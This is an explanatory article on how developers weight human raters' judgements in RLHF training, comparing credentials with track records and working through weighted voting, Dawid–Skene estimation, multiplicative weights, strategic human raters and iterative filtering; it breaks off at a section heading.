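# Credentials or track record: how raters of AI feedback get their authority

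## What raters do and how they come to have influence

Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems train them partly on the judgements of raters, people who score, rank or label the systems' outputs, usually for pay. Raters disagree often enough that developers have to decide whose ratings count and how much. They can fix each rater's influence before the work starts, based on degree, job title or assigned role, or adjust it over time based on how well the person has rated so far.

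Rater authority is how much a rater's judgement affects the result. It can come from being admitted to the pool of raters, from the weight their ratings get in the average, or from the power to settle disputes.

### How ratings train a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of text. It then writes fluently but reproduces the errors and abuse in that text. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, raters rank the model's outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same item. Third, a second model learns from the rankings to score any output. Fourth, the developer trains the original model to produce outputs that score highly.

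OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-known early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 hired contractors began by writing example answers for the system to imitate. The system then produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, each recording which of two answers the contractor preferred. This ranking stage used about 33,000 prompts.

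Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a comparison gives developers little information, since the winner is only better than the other answer and both may be wrong. Some early interfaces let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but developers still reduced it to a win or loss for training.

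The second model in the process is the reward model: a model trained on human ratings to predict which outputs people prefer. It gives each answer a single number, the reward. To get from comparisons to rewards, most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in full. The probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

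$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, and equal rewards give an even split. To fit the reward model, the developer runs this calculation backwards, starting with the raters' choices and adjusting the model until its rewards make those choices as probable as possible.

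In the last step, the system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system from drifting too far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues use a number, beta, for how strongly training favours high scores. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by *e* raised to the power of beta times the difference in their rewards. If that difference is 1, the odds are multiplied by 2.7 when beta is 1 and by 148 when beta is 5, so a modest difference in rewards can become a large difference in behaviour.

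Developers usually repeat the process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems whose developers keep updating the preference data and the reward model. AI models now supply some of the ratings, though Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest systems is unknown.

### Where authority enters

The standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random errors about a single right answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the system to "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Those contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and on the rest the label depended on which of them the company happened to ask.

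*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes how 14 people labelled the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising. To take part, each had to score at least 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance and has a maximum of 1. All 14 passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. Anyone who fails an admission test has no influence on the labels, and no later step can restore it. OpenAI also used a test to screen its contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs.

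Once raters are selected, their votes usually count equally. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that common training methods even treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Weighting raters unequally can change the result a great deal. Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and seven choose A. Fitting that pair alone puts A's reward 0.85 above B's (the natural logarithm of 7/3). If the three dissenters are specialists whose votes count double, the tally becomes 7 to 6 and the gap shrinks to 0.15. With beta at 5, the larger gap multiplies the odds of A over B by about 69, and the smaller one by about 2.

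The method of combining votes also gives some raters more weight than others. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, Bradley–Terry fitting orders answers as the Borda count does, by their average share of the vote against the alternatives. This favours answers few people object to. Many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which produces the Copeland rule, where answers are ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win. A dissenting minority always lowers an answer's Borda score, but it affects the Copeland score only if it is large enough to flip a contest.

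The people who write gold items also have authority over the raters tested on them. A gold item is a test item with an answer fixed in advance, which developers mix into the ordinary work to grade raters. A rater who disagrees with that answer is wrong by definition. In the Bangladesh project, gold items made up 2% of the work. When a rater's agreement fell below the threshold, the organisers paused that person, retrained them and reviewed the affected batches.

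In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) give that authority only to people with professional standing. Senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, supply the standards in interviews. A largely separate pool of experts, such as tenured scholars and journalists who have covered one beat for decades, applies those standards to produce the gold set. Goldfarb and colleagues use the set to grade automated judges, while other projects grade people, but in both cases the grades depend on the people who made the set.

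Projects settle disagreements between raters in different ways. In the Bangladesh project, two people labelled each comment, and a senior validator decided when they differed, with a small panel for difficult cases. Goldfarb and colleagues also send disagreements to a senior expert, but where reasonable experts disagree fundamentally, they ask a larger group and, if that fails, take a majority vote. Other projects have almost no procedure for this. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) traced the labels in a multilingual benchmark, a standard test set for AI models. When two raters disagreed and no third person reviewed the item, the released label was the first rater's in 98.7% of cases. The first rater's influence in those cases came from neither qualifications nor a track record.

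Outsiders can rarely reconstruct such decisions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 labelling tasks from language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the raters' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but their training for only 18.7%, and they often left out how disagreements were resolved. Researchers may have trained raters or resolved disagreements without reporting it.

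### Credentials and track records

A credential is a qualification held before the rating work begins, such as a degree, licence, job title or assigned role. A track record is a score computed from a rater's earlier ratings. In the Bangladesh project, the senior validator had authority because of their role, while the ordinary raters kept theirs by continuing to pass checks. A screening test comes before the main work, as a credential does, but it measures how well someone rates, so it is perhaps best thought of as a very short track record.

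A rater's track record requires a standard to score the ratings against, and the choice of standard determines what a high score means. The clearest standard is a known outcome. If a rater judges a proof correct and a proof-checking program later accepts it, the rater was right, whatever the developer or the other raters believed.

A developer can also score raters against its own answers. Coyne notes that OpenAI compared prospective InstructGPT raters' rankings with those of its researchers. A high score shows that a rater predicts the developer's answers well, but not that those answers are right. That may be enough for the developer if it wants raters to extend its own judgement rather than supply independent evidence or speak for the public.

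The remaining option, consensus scoring, is to score raters against one another. Huang and colleagues estimate the likely true preference for every pair and the reliability of every rater together, using each estimate to refine the other. They then give more influence in training to pairs on which the reliable raters agree. A variant, *RE-PO* (2025), compares raters with the model being trained instead, and gives less weight to those whose labels keep conflicting with the model's changing preferences. Consensus scoring is circular, because the raters whose reliability is in doubt also supply the answers used to measure it. A rater who sides with the majority scores well whether or not the majority is right, and that score then gives the majority's later judgments more weight.

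Some researchers would measure raters by their own consistency rather than against an outside standard. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing a rater some pairs twice and counting how often the choice stays the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds checks on whether a judgement stays the same when the framing or order changes, and suggests weighting raters by the result. Such checks detect carelessness without penalising unusual tastes, but they miss consistent bad habits, such as always picking the longer answer.

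### Ratings of fact and ratings of preference

Two rating tasks may look much the same on a rater's screen but differ in what counts as a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two examples. In the first, people mark claims as true, false or unverifiable, and a rater who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" as false has made an error. In the second, people decide whether a remark such as "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. Each rater may have a stable answer of their own, and an error is a departure from that answer, for example because the rater was tired or missed the sarcasm.

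A rater's past accuracy has a clear meaning only for ratings of fact. A rater who finds forty jokes offensive where colleagues find ten has a lower threshold for offence, and counting right and wrong answers cannot establish that the threshold is wrong.

An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, shows how much the instructions affect the kind of rating a developer collects. Sixty people in three groups of twenty labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Average agreement was 73.9% in the group asked for their personal feeling, 72.5% in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 93.7% in the group given detailed written criteria. Röttger and colleagues conclude that agreement cannot measure a rater's performance when the task invites subjective views. When there is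 a detailed rulebook, agreement can roughly measure how faithfully a rater applies it, but someone still has to choose the rules.

Coyne adds that some questions about values have factual answers. For example, a good survey could answer "Would most people in this community find this offensive?" A rater could build up a real record on questions like that one, but it would be a record of knowing what other people think. A person might do well at it while disagreeing with the majority every time.

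Ordinary comparisons tend to mix questions of fact with questions of preference. One medical answer may be accurate but cold and the other warm but slightly wrong, and the rater's single click records only an overall preference. Lambert notes that when a question is purely factual, as in much of mathematics, a program can often check the answers and create the preference data without a human. Developers therefore tend to need human raters most where a rater's track record is hardest to score.

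### The dispute

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked the more general question of how laypeople should decide which of several rival experts to believe. *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts* lists the five kinds of evidence Goldman recommends, including independent evidence that someone is an expert, which would cover credentials, and the person's track record. The same article objects that the list can't be used in fields without a shared framework for settling questions. Much of what raters judge lacks such a framework.

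Credentials have the practical advantage of being available from the start. A developer beginning a project on medical advice has no past ratings to consult but can ask raters for their licences. Credentials are also hard to fake in bulk, because one person can open a thousand accounts but cannot easily obtain a thousand medical licences. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that subject knowledge also changes what a rater notices. A novice reading an answer about an illness may go by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it judges the urgency correctly. The researchers work for Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations from expert panels, so they have a stake in the claim. But they also say that domain knowledge is insufficient, and they put every candidate through practice cases before admission.

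That extra step reflects the main weakness of credentials, which is that they are coarse. Two cardiologists with the same licence may differ widely in how carefully they read a chatbot's answer. Requiring credentials also excludes some people whose judgement a developer would want. Coyne points to the argument that often only people in a certain position can anticipate how a decision will harm them, and being in that position doesn't earn them a credential.

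Records measure the work itself. Anyone can earn one, and a record can fall when a qualified person grows careless. But a record needs a standard, with all the difficulties above, and it takes time to build. A newcomer, meaning a rater with little or no track record, may be excellent but unable to show it yet. Liu and colleagues model a rater who judges some share of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest, and calculate how many pairs an expert must inspect to tell a careful rater from a careless one. The expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 pairs on three of the four preference datasets they examined, because opinion on most pairs was close to evenly split, and far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. They consider the larger inspection infeasible to repeat every week for a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week. A company that could afford it could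 hire the experts to do the rating instead, but would then need some way to assess the experts.

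## When weighting raters by past accuracy improves the result

Mathematicians worked out decades ago how much weight to give each rater's vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proof is valid, when you know how often each rater is right. Their rule can be more accurate than counting votes equally or relying on the best single rater, but it needs reliable estimates of each rater's accuracy and raters who make their mistakes independently.

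### The best weights when accuracy is known

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which deals with people who share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it. A rater who is right with probability *p* gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the group adopts the answer with more total weight behind it. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the same theorem and cite a proof by Shapley from 1979.

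*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a compact version of the reasoning, which starts with two equally likely answers, A and B. A rater who is right 90% of the time votes for A nine times as often when A is correct as when B is, so that vote multiplies the odds on A by 9. A vote for B from a rater who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds on B by 1.5. If the raters err independently, the developer can combine these factors and pick the more probable answer, and no other rule can improve on that. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the factors 9 and 1.5 become weights of 2.20 and 0.41. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so the developer should count that rater's vote for the other answer.

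When one rater who is right 90% of the time works with four who are each right 60% of the time, an equal-vote majority is right 78.6% of the time. Under the weighted rule, the four weaker raters have a combined weight of 1.62, which is too little to overrule the strong rater. The strong rater therefore decides every question, and the group is right 90% of the time. Six of the weaker raters would all have to agree to outvote the strong one.

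Weaker raters contribute nothing in some groups but help in others. Shapley and Grofman consider two raters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. The best single rater is right 90% of the time, an equal vote 87.7% and a weighted vote 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two strong raters decide the answer when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

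A rater's weight depends only on that rater's own accuracy, so a developer can compute it once and use it in any group. How much influence the weight gives depends on the other raters in the group. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three raters are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule is to always follow the third. If the first rater improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, and the other two can outvote the third rater even though the third is still right 70% of the time.

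All of this assumes that the scores are correct. If the rater scored at 90% is really right 60% of the time, that rater still decides every question in the group of five. The weighted vote is then right 60% of the time, while equal voting would be right 68.3% of the time. Letting that rater decide beats equal voting only if the rater's true accuracy is above about 73%. A cautious developer might cap the rater's weight at three votes, so that the other four can overrule that rater when they all agree. The cap lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.0% if the score is correct, but raises it from 60% to 63.6% if the rater's true accuracy is 60%.

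Raters who share a source of error can do as much damage. Suppose the strong rater works with six raters who are each right 60% of the time and who all look up their answers on the same unreliable website. They always vote together, so the bloc is also right 60% of the time, but its combined weight of 2.43 exceeds the strong rater's 2.20 and it wins every dispute. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating such a bloc as one voter, with a weight based on the bloc's accuracy. They also describe a case in which one of three raters is certain to be wrong and nobody knows which one, so a unanimous vote is always mistaken.

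Weighting matters most when only a few people judge each item. With equal votes, about 40 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time would together be right about as often as a single 90% rater. Berend and Kontorovich show that the weighted vote's chance of error falls roughly exponentially as the sum of (*p* − ½)*w* across raters grows, where *p* is a rater's accuracy and *w* is their weight, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A 90% rater adds 0.88 to that sum and a 60% rater adds 0.04, so by this measure one rater at 90% counts as much as about 22 at 60%.

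The rule also depends on one answer being right. When none is, Shapley and Grofman suggest that "correct" can mean whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. On a question of taste, *p* would then measure how often a rater agrees with that majority, and a rater who usually disagreed would get a negative weight.

### A credential as a starting estimate

In practice, developers have to estimate how accurate their raters are. The obvious estimate is the share of gold items a rater gets right, but it is unreliable when the rater has answered only a few. A newcomer who gets three out of three right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the formula gives them infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich simulated panels of five raters with randomly chosen accuracies. With the raw shares, the formula needed about 60 gold items per rater, on average, to outperform a cruder rule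 that weights each rater by how far their share exceeds one half.

A developer can avoid this by beginning with an estimate and letting the evidence revise it. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which in effect credits the rater with *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones before the work starts. After *m* graded items, of which the rater gets *k* right, the best weight is

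$$w = \ln\frac{a+k}{b+m-k}$$

In the simulation, this rule did better than the other two at every sample size. It had an advantage, though, because Berend and Kontorovich gave it the distribution they had drawn the raters' accuracies from.

A credential can supply the starting estimate of a rater's accuracy. Suppose a developer starts a licensed physician at Beta(9, 1), an estimated accuracy of 90%, and an unlicensed newcomer at Beta(6, 4), or 60%. If both then get 75% of their graded items right, the estimates converge toward 75%, reaching 80% and 70% after 20 items.

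| Graded items | Credentialed rater | Newcomer | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 0.757 | 0.743 | 1.1 |

After 40 items, the physician's advantage has shrunk from more than five to one to about four to three. This approach uses both credentials and track records, and the credential matters a great deal at first but hardly at all after a few hundred checks.

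Without any graded items, the estimates stay at 0.90 and 0.60. The physician keeps more than five times the newcomer's weight however well either of them works, and the developer never learns whether the starting figures were wrong. This happens with many preference ratings and with expert judgements that nobody else can check.

The developer also has to choose how quickly the estimate should respond to new evidence. Beta(90, 10) starts at 0.90 too, but for a rater who gets 75% of items right, the estimate would still be 0.857 after 40 items and 0.80 after 200. Beta(90, 10) is the better starting point only if people with the credential really are about 90% accurate and differ little from one another. The developer could test that on earlier raters with the same credential.

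### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Gold items take work to create, since someone has to establish the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate without gold items. They applied the method to medical records, where observers may record different things about a patient and the true answer is unavailable.

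A developer can estimate raters' accuracy without knowing the correct answers by looking at how often the raters agree. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, make errors independently, and are as likely to miss a "yes" as a "no". The first two will agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The developer can work out the raters' accuracies from those three percentages, because only one set of better-than-chance accuracies produces them. Raters who were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would produce the same percentages, but every estimated answer would be reversed. The votes alone can't rule this out, so the developer has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance.

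The documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a program from a crowdsourcing company, divides the method into two alternating steps, one estimating the answers and the other estimating the raters' errors. On yes-or-no items the whole procedure runs like this:

1. Make a first guess at each item's answer from the votes. If four of five raters said "yes", the guess might be "yes" with probability 0.8.
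2. Score every rater against the guesses, with partial credit. A "yes" on that item earns 0.8 of a right answer and a "no" earns 0.2. The full method scores each rater separately on the probable "yes" items and the probable "no" items, because some people miss many errors but rarely report false ones.
3. Use the scores to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, as in the log-odds rule.
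4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Huang and colleagues' method for preference data belongs to the same family. It estimates raters' reliability and the likely true preferences together. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the key assumption in Dawid and Skene's model is that, once the true answer is fixed, one rater's response gives no further information about another's. When most raters share an error, this assumption fails, and the method can score the raters who make the error above those who don't.

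Suppose five raters check 1,000 items and three of them learned the same outdated rule. All five are right on 800 items. On the other 200, the three give the same wrong answer and the remaining two are right. On those 200 items, the first guess assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.6, its share of the vote. Scoring the raters against that guess puts the three mistaken raters at 92% accuracy and the other two at 88%. Weighting the votes by these scores raises the probability of the wrong answer to about 0.97. After a few more rounds of scoring and weighting, the mistaken raters score close to 100% and the other two close to 80%, although the mistaken raters are actually right 80% of the time and the other two 100%.

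Collecting more items of the same kind would not help. If three 80% raters erred independently, they would all be wrong together on only about 8 items in 1,000, so 200 joint errors count in the calculation as overwhelming evidence that the other two raters are at fault. A few gold items would not help much either. If the developer fixed the answers to 20 of the 1,000 items, including four of the disputed ones, the mistaken raters' estimated accuracy would fall only to 99.6%. To expose the problem, the developer would have to score the raters on the gold items separately.

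Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that in the extreme case where one rater is always right and all the others are always wrong, the method may settle on the majority's wrong answer every time. They also show that it gives raters a reason to conform. Suppose a rater expects four colleagues to say "yes", and the method starts by assuming that everyone is right 70% of the time. If the colleagues do say "yes", the method credits the rater with 0.99 of a right answer for saying "yes" and only 0.07 for saying "no", whatever the truth is.

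Even without shared errors, a single score can mislead when raters are good at different things. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses a pool in which some raters know only one type of item and the rest know only the other. Simple majority voting approaches the right answers exponentially fast, while Dawid and Skene's method does so much more slowly. A developer could keep separate scores for each type of item, but would also have to estimate which raters specialise in which type.

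### Updating weights after every round

The methods so far assume that each rater has a stable accuracy. Another approach, multiplicative weights, drops both that assumption and the independence assumption. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published an early version in 1989. It requires the correct answers, but only after the raters have given theirs.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adapt the approach to raters who help train language models. Every rater starts with a weight of 1. In each round the raters see pairs of answers and report, for each pair, the probability that the first is better, and the system takes the weighted average of their reports. When the truth arrives, the system reduces each rater's weight:

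$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,(1-\alpha\,\ell)$$

Here *ℓ* is the rater's loss, the squared gap between the report and the truth (1 or 0), averaged over the round. The step size *α* controls how much a given loss reduces the rater's weight. All the weights fall, but those of accurate raters fall more slowly. With *α* at 0.053, a rater who loses 0.05 per round still has a weight of 0.26 after 500 rounds, while one who loses 0.25 per round has a weight of 0.0012, about 220 times less.

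The theory judges such a system by its regret, which is its total loss over all the rounds minus the total loss of the best single rater, whom nobody could have identified in advance. For *N* raters and *T* rounds, and with a suitable *α*, Hao and Duan prove that

$$\text{regret} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

The proof tracks the sum of all the raters' weights. This sum shrinks a lot whenever the raters' weighted average loss is high, but it can never fall below the weight of the best rater, which shrinks slowly. Together, these facts imply that the group's total loss exceeds the best rater's by at most (ln *N*)/*α* + 9*αT*/8. The first term comes from not knowing at the start which rater is best, and the second comes from reacting too strongly to each round. A larger step size *α* reduces the first term and increases the second, and the value that balances them gives the bound above.

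Because the bound grows with the square root of *T*, the regret per round approaches zero as rounds accumulate, but this may take a long time. A system that ignored its raters and always answered 0.5 would lose 0.25 per round, so the guarantee is of little use until the bound per round falls below 0.25. With five raters, this takes 116 rounds, or more than two years if a round lasts a week, as in Hao and Duan's example. The bound covers the worst case, and a real system would often learn faster.

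The theorem for multiplicative weights guarantees only a result close to what the best single rater would achieve alone, which is a modest standard if that rater is right 60% of the time. The log-odds rule can do better than anyone in the group, but only if the raters err independently. Multiplicative weights loses some of that potential accuracy, but its guarantee holds however the raters' errors are related.

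### Raters who try to gain weight

When past accuracy determines influence, raters have a reason to report something other than what they believe. Hao and Duan give an example in which a system awards a weight of 1 to any report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 to a report within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A rater who thinks option A has a 60% chance of being better can expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 60%, but 0.6 for reporting 80% or more.

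Hao and Duan's scheme uses squared error to remove the temptation to exaggerate. A rater who believes 60% and reports 60% expects a loss of 0.24. Reporting 80% raises the expected loss to 0.28, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.40. Hao and Duan prove that honest reports maximise a rater's expected weight in every round if the rater wants as much total weight as possible and the system eventually learns the truth about each pair.

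Hedge, a standard version of multiplicative weights, favours raters who exaggerate because it multiplies each weight by *e* to the power of minus a learning rate times the loss. The effect is small when weights change slowly. A rater who thinks an outcome is 80% likely does best by reporting about 80.5% at a learning rate of 0.05, and about 90% at a rate of 1.

The proof of honesty covers a rater's expected total weight, but influence depends on the rater's share of everyone's weight, and Hao and Duan acknowledge that extending the result to more complicated goals is difficult. A rater may also care less about weight than about what the trained model does. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and show that a single rater can do great damage to some existing training methods by overstating a preference about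 a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. A strategyproof method, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, must either obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. With *k* raters, its worst-case result is therefore at least *k* times worse for the group than the best achievable one.

That result allows for any pattern of preferences, and more is possible under milder conditions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method based on the median of the raters' estimated preferences, which under further assumptions leaves only a small incentive to misreport. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary training approaches a strategyproof rule when raters can change only which answer they pick, not how strongly they seem to prefer it. Neither approach weights raters by their records. A rater with an agenda could still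 answer honestly where the system checks answers and misreport elsewhere.

A more accurate newcomer can need many rounds to overtake an established rater who starts with more weight. Hao and Duan calculate that this time grows only with the logarithm of the initial gap, and so describe the adjustment as quick. But if the established rater starts with ten times the newcomer's weight and loses 0.1 more per round, the newcomer needs about 430 rounds to catch up, assuming five raters and a step size tuned for 500 rounds. The developer can shorten the wait by giving the newcomer a higher starting weight, and a credential is one possible reason to do so.

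### Experiments and the source of truth

Hao and Duan's first experiments used Reddit posts and pairs of machine-written summaries, but a computer randomly generated both the raters' preferences and the preferences treated as true. As the theory predicts, the more accurate simulated raters ended up with more weight, and regret per round fell towards zero. It stayed well above zero when the reports were averaged equally or when the median was used. The experiments confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about how people rate summaries.

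The 2026 paper begins with another simulation, in which the best of five raters held more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the system could consult only one rater per round, the best rater's share took 2,500 rounds to reach about 80%. Hao and Duan then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether a radio channel was busy or idle. The raters were radio receivers, each with its own noisy estimate of whether someone was transmitting. Training ran for 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.

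Hao and Duan's scheme scored highest, and the median came second. The other methods included a Dawid–Skene-type method, Hedge, and the method from *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), which applies log-odds weights to experts as it learns their accuracy. The score was the share of test questions that the trained model got right and the original GPT-2 got wrong, so it ignored questions that only the original got right. Hao and Duan attribute the weak results of Hedge and several other methods to strategic misreporting. By their formula, though, raters have only a slight incentive to exaggerate under Hedge when the learning rate is low, so its weak result probably depends on how heavily the simulated raters misreported.

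Radio channels suited the scheme because the system could find out afterwards whether a channel had been busy. The other application Hao and Duan discuss is traffic prediction, where California's network of nearly 40,000 road sensors can later confirm whether a route was congested. They allow for faulty readings, but if the check is wrong with probability *ε*, the bound on regret per round rises by 2*ε*, so an error rate of one in ten adds 0.2. The errors must also be independent of the raters' reports, which rules out using the raters' consensus as the check.

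The 2024 paper proposes learning the truth about chatbot answers from customers' experience once the model is in use. This works if customers can tell which answer was better. But a patient may prefer a reassuring answer to an accurate one and never discover the error. The system would then give less weight to the rater who had spotted it. In the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan note that checks like the road sensors are unavailable in generic crowdsourcing, such as tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

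*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to payment schemes for cases where nobody can observe the truth, designed to reward honesty by comparing raters' reports with one another. These schemes can discourage raters from misreporting what they believe, but raters who share a mistaken belief would still report it in good faith.

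## How scoring raters against one another entrenches the first ones

Consensus scoring grades raters by their agreement with one another. Iterative filtering applies it to ratings on a scale, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. The developer averages the ratings, gives more weight to the raters near the average, averages again with the new weights, and repeats until the result settles. This filters out careless raters and crude cheats. It can also entrench raters who already have influence, because they shape the standard that then determines everyone's influence, including their own.

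### Averaging, weighting and averaging again

Laureti, Moret and colleagues set out the method in 2006, in *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, for websites where people of very different expertise rate books, films or sellers. It uses three formulas in turn:

$$c_j=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad d_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_j (x_{ij}-c_j)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{d_i^{\,s}}$$

Here *x* is rater *i*'s rating of item *j*, *c* is the consensus on that item, *M* is the number of items, and *d* is the rater's average squared distance from the consensus. The exponent *s* controls how severely the method penalizes distance. Every rater starts with the same weight *w*.

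The choice *s* = 1 is justified in much the same way as the log-odds rule for yes-or-no questions. If raters err independently and without bias, and the developer knows each one's typical squared error, the most accurate average weights each rater by one over that error. Iterative filtering uses each rater's distance from the consensus in place of the unknown error. Laureti and colleagues simulated 100 raters judging 100 items worth between 10 and 20 points, with typical errors ranging from 1 to 5 points. By their formulas, the weighting roughly halves the mean squared error of a plain average.

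The method also limits what a single cheat can do. In a plain average, a rater can always raise an item's score further by exaggerating more. With *s* = 1, exaggerating also moves the rater further from the consensus, and past a certain point the rater loses more influence than they gain.

In *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007) tested a variant on 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. They added 237 fake raters who gave the lowest mark to everything except one favourite film. The fake raters moved the filtered scores less than half as far as they moved the plain averages (267 against 638, summed over all films). When the fake raters gave random marks instead, the shifts were 182 and 259.

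In those tests, genuine raters outnumbered the fakes four to one. Laureti and colleagues explain that the method can detect biases that are small, confined to a minority, or scattered randomly around zero. It cannot detect a bias that all raters share, because a shared bias leaves the distances between them unchanged.

### One set of ratings, two answers

Suppose three early raters give a chatbot's answer 0.4 and four newcomers give it 0.8. Each rater's weight is 1/(d² + 0.01), where d is the distance between their rating and the consensus. The 0.01 keeps the weight finite when a rating matches the consensus exactly.

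If all seven start with equal weight, the first average is 0.629. The newcomers are 0.171 away from it and the early raters 0.229, so each newcomer gets a weight of 25.4 and each early rater 16.1. This moves the average to 0.671, closer to the newcomers, which increases their advantage in the next round.

Now suppose the newcomers start at a weight of 0.2 and the early raters at 1, because only the early raters have a track record. The first average is 0.484, which is closer to the early raters' scores, and every later round moves it closer still.

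| Round | Equal starting weights | Newcomers start at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.629 | 0.484 |
| 2 | 0.671 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.723 | 0.456 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.448 |
| Final | 0.781 | 0.440 |

The ratings and the rule are the same in both columns, but the early minority wins in the second. Although the starting weights are used only in the first average, they decide the outcome because that average determines which raters count as close to the consensus.

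The early raters began with five times a newcomer's weight and ended with 12 times, although nobody learned whether any of the ratings was right. When raters are scored on gold items instead, a similar head start shrinks if both groups do equally well.

The tipping point is a consensus of 0.551. To get above it, the four newcomers need to start with more than about 0.45 of an early rater's weight. Adding more newcomers can also raise the consensus past that point. Five newcomers starting at 0.2 would leave the consensus balanced exactly at 0.5. Six would win from any starting weight, because with six the lower answer is no longer stable.

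Newcomers can lose most of their weight even if they start with full weight. De Kerchove and Van Dooren suggest carrying the current weights forward when ratings change over time, instead of resetting them to be equal. Suppose a developer does this with the rule in the example, and the four newcomers join one at a time. Each starts with as much weight as an early rater, and the calculation settles before the next one arrives. The consensus is 0.408 after the first arrival, then 0.417, 0.427 and 0.440 after the next three. Each newcomer faces three established raters and gets little help from the earlier newcomers, because they have already lost most of their weight. A fifth newcomer would raise the consensus to 0.785.

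A newcomer can avoid a low weight by copying the consensus. When the consensus is 0.44, a rating of 0.4 gets 12 times the weight of a rating of 0.8. Raters on Community Notes, the programme on X in which users rate one another's notes, have faced a similar temptation. If newcomers copy, the developer will see agreement grow and may conclude that the early raters were right.

De Kerchove and Van Dooren note that the 2006 rule can have several solutions, which may be informative if they reflect "two opinion trends". A developer can look for such a split by running the calculation from several sets of starting weights. If the results differ, the raters are divided and the starting weights determine which side the result favors.

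### Rules with a single answer

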